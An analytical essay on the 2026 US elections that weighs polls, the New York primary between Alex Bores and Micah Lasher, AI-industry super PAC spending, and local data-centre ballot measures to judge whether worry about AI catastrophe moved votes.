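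Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), spent about $8 million against Bores. It wants light regulation of AI, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, a rival network whose backers include Anthropic, spent about $13 million supporting Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from all groups supporting Bores at $19 million.

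Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had 39% of the vote in the count Rogelberg reported three days later. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came a distant third. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that a few thousand votes separated the top two.

Bores lost the Democratic primary even though he was the best-known supporter of AI regulation running for Congress, had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him, and faced voters who tend to favour regulation. His loss is poor evidence that voters don't care much about AI, mainly because Lasher also wanted strict rules. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so a voter who feared an AI catastrophe could back either candidate. The primary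 tested whether voters reward a candidate for putting AI first, which is a harder test than whether they prefer a candidate who wants AI regulated.

Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and Nadler, for whom he had once worked. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher. Including the $8 million from Leading the Future, outside groups spent about $18 million to stop Bores or elect Lasher, almost as much as the $19 million spent for Bores.

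Some of the support for Bores may have put off voters who were wary of AI. Because Anthropic backed Public First, Schlossberg accused Bores of being "in the pocket of big tech", and Lasher claimed he was better placed to regulate AI because no big AI company backed him. Voters who distrusted the whole industry might therefore have voted against the candidate most associated with AI safety.

The attacks may also have helped Bores. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores close to winning. Calvin wants more AI regulation, which is a reason to credit the backlash. The $19 million spent in support of Bores explains the rise at least as well, and the two effects can't be separated in a single race.

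No published poll appears to have asked voters in the district why they chose as they did. Even a win for Bores would have been weak evidence that worry about catastrophe affects votes, because when he explained to NOTUS why people would care about AI, his example was a child who becomes obsessed with a chatbot.

Before the vote, Public First's chair, Brad Carson, warned against "reading too much" into the result, because issues other than AI might influence it. He also argued that a very narrow loss would prove that AI regulation had political support. His warning was sounder than this argument, because a well-funded candidate with a record in the state Assembly can come close for many reasons.

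### What canvassers heard

Volunteers who canvassed for Bores had a more encouraging experience. One, who had canvassed for about 160 hours for various campaigns since 2020, reported that about 90% of the voters they spoke to were willing to have a full conversation about AI, including the danger of losing control of it. This surprised the volunteer, because canvassers usually have to start from whatever the voter already cares about.

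Such reports are some evidence that people no longer find the subject absurd, but much weaker evidence about votes. People who stop to talk to a canvasser with a Bores leaflet are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours, and agreeing with a friendly stranger is easy. Other people who discussed the report doubted that voters meant the same thing by "losing control". Many may have been thinking of companies and governments using AI in ways that ordinary people can't influence. The volunteer also avoided asking anyone whether extinction worried them more than unemployment, which is closer to the choice that would matter in an election.

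Even by the volunteer's own estimate, canvassing had a modest effect on votes. The volunteer had four to eight persuasive conversations an hour and thought each made a voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores. If that means 15 percentage points, an hour of canvassing gained about one vote.

### Other races with AI money

By late June, groups concerned with AI had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections. Rogelberg, citing the AI publication Transformer, attributes $22 million to groups favouring innovation and nearly $28 million to groups favouring safety. Rogelberg concludes that AI companies were getting very little in return across 35 elections.

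These groups' win rates are not very informative, though. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. At that point, the New York primary was the only race in which both sides had spent heavily against each other. Kovacevich doubted that AI was a top priority for voters, but thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

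Two Republican primaries in Utah, held on the same day as New York's, give conflicting evidence. In one, Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, won a nomination for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He had campaigned against political spending by AI super PACs and technology billionaires. So Republican voters in at least one state legislative district were willing to nominate a candidate who had defied a Republican president on AI.

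In the other race, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had tried to make his position on a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore had stressed the importance of data centres to national security and called for local communities to have a say, but had not opposed the project. Axios concluded from the day's results that challenging the AI industry isn't politically toxic. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that challenging the industry wins votes.

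### What voters said in November

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats did well and few voters gave AI as their main reason. The largest source is the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) adds that about one in ten voters named immigration as the top issue facing the country, and about one in ten named health care. About four in ten named the economy and about three in ten named democracy, which leaves about a tenth for all other issues combined, so AI's share can't have been large.

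The Republican pollster Cygnal found an even smaller role for AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), an account of a Newsweek webinar, quotes Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, calling AI "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Mills gives neither the question's wording nor the number of respondents. "Bottom option" suggests that people picked from a list. If each person could pick only one item, 1% is about the same as the results of similar questions asked before the election. It would then mean that AI was almost nobody's main reason, but it wouldn't show how many people gave AI some weight.

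The same poll suggests that voters did care about AI. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters could say this about many issues, and more of them said it about government corruption and the cost of living (about nine in ten each), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

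An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much these answers depend on how the question is asked. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for the late-October survey of 1,952 registered voters. TrueDot asked a random half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes.

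The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about four points. OpenAI's interest in the result doesn't explain the gap either, because both halves came from the same survey. The direct question's wording implies that data centres had some influence, and many people accepted that. Asking the yes-or-no question first may cause the opposite error, if some people say no to avoid further questions. Still, if the NBC question exaggerated the influence to the same degree, about a third of voters gave AI and data centres real weight.

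The table puts the various results together. The October NBC poll comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Survey | What people were asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres as the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres as the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
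| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as a crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, yes-or-no question first | Data centres as an influence on their vote | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, direct question | Data centres as "a lot" or "some" influence | 57% |

Some of these results are probably not independent. EconoTimes reports that the research firm SSRS ran the AP Voter Poll for a group of news organisations that included NBC and CBS, so the networks' exit polls may be based largely on the same interviews. That would explain why both networks found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, and AP found that about three-quarters did.

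Most of the questions were about data centres, and none was about catastrophe. A voter who feared extinction from AI but did not object to data centres had no good way to express that fear in answering the questions.

### Forty out of 41

Local votes on data centres produced much clearer results. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests on 3 November, according to Mills, who cites the elections website Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or helped them. Lundry, who built a tracker of such measures, counted 46 wins for the restricting side in 47 contests. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota.

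Most of the contests were not close. Across Lundry's 47 measures, about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes favoured restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

The towns that voted don't represent the country, because opposition was probably stronger and better organised there than elsewhere. In Wilmington, for example, the question was on the ballot because residents had gathered signatures against the rezoning. But national surveys also show large majorities against local data centres, so the direction of the result is not in doubt.

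Lundry's figures also show that support for restrictions depended on what kind of restriction it was:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Bond required before a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
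| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Bans did much better than procedural measures. Harwood's measure would have made large industrial projects go through an outside review and a public hearing before the city could approve them, and roughly three-quarters of the 430 people who voted were against it. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll on AI rules, by contrast, standards were more popular than a ban. Perhaps people voting on data centres mostly wanted to keep a building away, while people answering questions about AI rules wanted the technology made safer. But there were only five procedural measures, and none mentioned data centres, so some voters may not have seen the connection.

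### Bills, water and land

People who oppose data centres mostly give local, practical reasons. In the TrueDot survey, the leading worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Bills, the grid and water accounted for about half of the answers. The 15% who named AI harms are the nearest thing in any of these surveys to evidence of a link with worry about catastrophe, but that group must include people worried about jobs, privacy or misinformation.

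Reporters and researchers give similar explanations for the backlash. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) names electricity rates, water and jobs as concerns shared across party lines. None of the three mentions fear that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control.

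Fear of catastrophe is unlikely to be the main reason people oppose data centres, even if some feel it without mentioning it, because their answers vary with location. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% over data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. A data centre in Nevada could train a dangerous AI system just as well as one in New Jersey, so someone who opposed data centres for fear of catastrophe would object to both. At least 25 of the 65 points of opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own town must therefore have another cause.

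The timing also suggests that growing fear of AI did not drive the opposition to data centres. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adults that ended on 19 July. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Growing fear should have raised these figures too. The survey ended before the full extent of the Hugging Face hack became known, so fear of AI may have played a larger part by November.

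Some evidence suggests that unease about AI contributes to opposition to data centres. The AI Policy Institute found that AI guardrails made people more willing to accept a local data centre. In the Newsweek webinar, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the facilities. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless", complained that nobody worked in them, and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Their fear seems to be more about who benefits from a changing economy than about machines that people can't stop.

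The local votes also can't show what people would pay for safety, because most voters who expected a data centre to raise their electricity bill had a financial reason to vote against it. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill.

### Whether data centres changed the larger races

Opponents of data centres mostly voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so this doesn't show that the issue won the party any votes. Lundry reports that in the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

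If 40% of voters were Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents, about 75% of all voters would oppose a local data centre, close to the 76% that CBS found. Democrats would make up 46% of those opponents and Republicans 33%. Democratic candidates would therefore have a clear lead among opponents of data centres even if nobody had changed their vote over the issue.

Most of the Republicans in that poll opposed a local data centre, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. If an issue this local did not lead many people to vote against their party, fear of an AI catastrophe probably would not have either.

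The Ohio Senate race is the best evidence that opposing data centres won votes. The Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". CBS News (2026) reported on election night that voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Brown. But he also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, and in a good year for Democrats he could have won without the advertisements. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres.

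Commentators disagree about how much this mattered. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem people could see and vote against. Reason calls it a data-centre election, but says that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats found it harder to stand out because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Mamo noticed that Abbott, for example, had become more sceptical of them as the election approached.

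That explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that the advertisements didn't work. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to choose this theme. Without random assignment, the comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Democrats may still have gained a reputation that helps them later. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground races. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign on the issue, published the figure from a Hart Research poll.

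### Voters without a choice

Most voters worried about AI catastrophe had no obvious way to act on that worry at the ballot box. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that party strategists had advised Democratic candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million to spend. Only a handful of progressive Democrats had made AI regulation a key part of their platform. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, told the Financial Times that candidates had little to gain from risking $20 million of hostile spending, and that often "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

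The threat was credible because the same approach had worked before. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which helped defeat Brown in Ohio in 2024. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups' spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future could therefore have influenced races in which it spent nothing, because candidates had seen what happened to Bores.

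Candidates may also have kept quiet because, like most of the congressional staff in Punchbowl News' survey, they expected AI to matter little to voters. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

Candidates' readiness to attack data centres suggests that money was only part of the reason more of them didn't campaign on AI safety. Brown and Hinojosa took on an industry with plenty to spend because they thought voters were angry about it. Presumably more candidates would have campaigned on AI safety if they had seen as much anger about that. But opposing a building is easier to explain in an advertisement than requiring tests for AI models, and Leading the Future was set up to fight rules for AI models.

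The 2026 races could rarely show whether worry about AI catastrophe affects votes. In most of them, neither candidate said much about the dangers of advanced AI. Candidates in the New York primary talked about regulating AI, but the two leading ones had both signed on to the same safety law. A race between Bores and someone who had voted against that law would have been more informative.
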